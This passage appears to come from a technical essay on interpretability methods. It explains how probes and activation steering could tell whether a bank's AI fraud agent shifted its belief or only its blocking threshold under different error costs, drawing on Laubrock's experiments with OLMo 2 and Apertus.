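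Laubrock copied activations from one version of a model into another as it read the same prompt, to find where the difference between the two versions arose. In the authorship task, copying the text's activations halfway through the network changed almost nothing, but copying those for the question and answer cue after it carried over most or all of the difference. By that depth, training had mainly changed how the model used the text to answer the question. In the earlier layers of Apertus, training had also changed how the model represented the text.

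### Reading a fraud probe at different costs

Laubrock didn't vary error costs either. To test whether its agent's belief had moved, the bank could train a probe for fraud on prompts that mention no costs, freeze it, and apply it to the same payments at several cost ratios. If the probe is well calibrated, its output for the payment with a 30% chance of fraud should be −0.85 in log-odds. At nine-to-one costs, the output should stay at −0.85 if the agent moved its threshold, but rise to 1.35 if it moved its belief. Unlike a belief inferred from a model's answers, this measurement would not come from anything the agent chose or stated.

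The bank would have to check the probe's average reading as well as its accuracy, because a uniform shift leaves the ranking of payments unchanged. It should also put the activations on the same scale at every cost ratio. Laubrock adjusted each of two versions of a model by its own average to compare how they separated true from false. Adjusting the activations at each cost ratio by their own average would subtract the shift the bank is looking for.

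The probe's result also depends on where in the prompt the bank reads the activations. In these models, the activations for a word depend on earlier words but not on later ones. If the prompt describes the payment before it gives the costs, the activations for the payment will be identical at every cost ratio, and a probe that reads them will show no change even in a belief-mover. The bank must either state the costs first or read the activations for words that come after both.

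Reading a probe at the last word of the prompt carries the opposite risk, because the decision is already forming. After OLMo 2 and Apertus were trained on example conversations, their direction for truth coincided with the direction along which their answers varied. A fraud probe read at that point might show a higher probability of fraud when the agent had only become more ready to block. The bank could reduce this risk by reading the probe while the agent answers a question that does not involve blocking, with the costs still in the prompt.

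A steady probe reading would not prove that the agent's belief was steady, because the prompt gives the payment's amount, time and recipient at every cost ratio, and the probe may only be recovering what those details imply. For short chat messages in Laubrock's authorship task, a classifier that only counted words and word pairs had a d' of 1.73, while probes of the models had a median d' of 1.35. The probe results therefore did not show that the models had formed any judgement about who wrote the messages.

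The agent may also decide without using the information the probe reads, as the base models did with negated statements. Its activations could still contain the information needed to put the chance of fraud at 30%, while its choice depended on another internal estimate that had risen to 79%.

One check is whether the agent's choices follow the probe from payment to payment. Laubrock trained OLMo 2 on about 2,000 news articles correctly labeled as human or AI-written, then asked it whether chat messages were written by a human or an AI. Its answers correlated at 0.68 with a news-authorship probe, compared with 0.04 after training on random labels. The correlation was still 0.63 after controlling for a word-counting classifier's predictions. Both the probe and the trained model's answers ranked the chats backwards, so the answers followed the probe even where it was wrong.

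A correlation could still have another cause, so the bank should also change the activations. It could take the average difference between the agent's activations at nine-to-one costs and at equal costs, then add it to the activations while the agent answers a prompt that mentions no costs and asks whether to freeze the customer's account. If the costs had raised the agent's belief in fraud, the added difference should make it more likely to freeze the account and raise the probability of fraud it states. If the costs had only lowered its threshold for blocking, neither should change. The bank would need to word the question so that "Yes" means freezing the account in one version and leaving it open in another, in case the difference only made the agent more likely to answer "Yes". It should also compare the result with the effect of random changes of the same size, since an artificial change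 can affect an answer through a mechanism the agent does not normally use.
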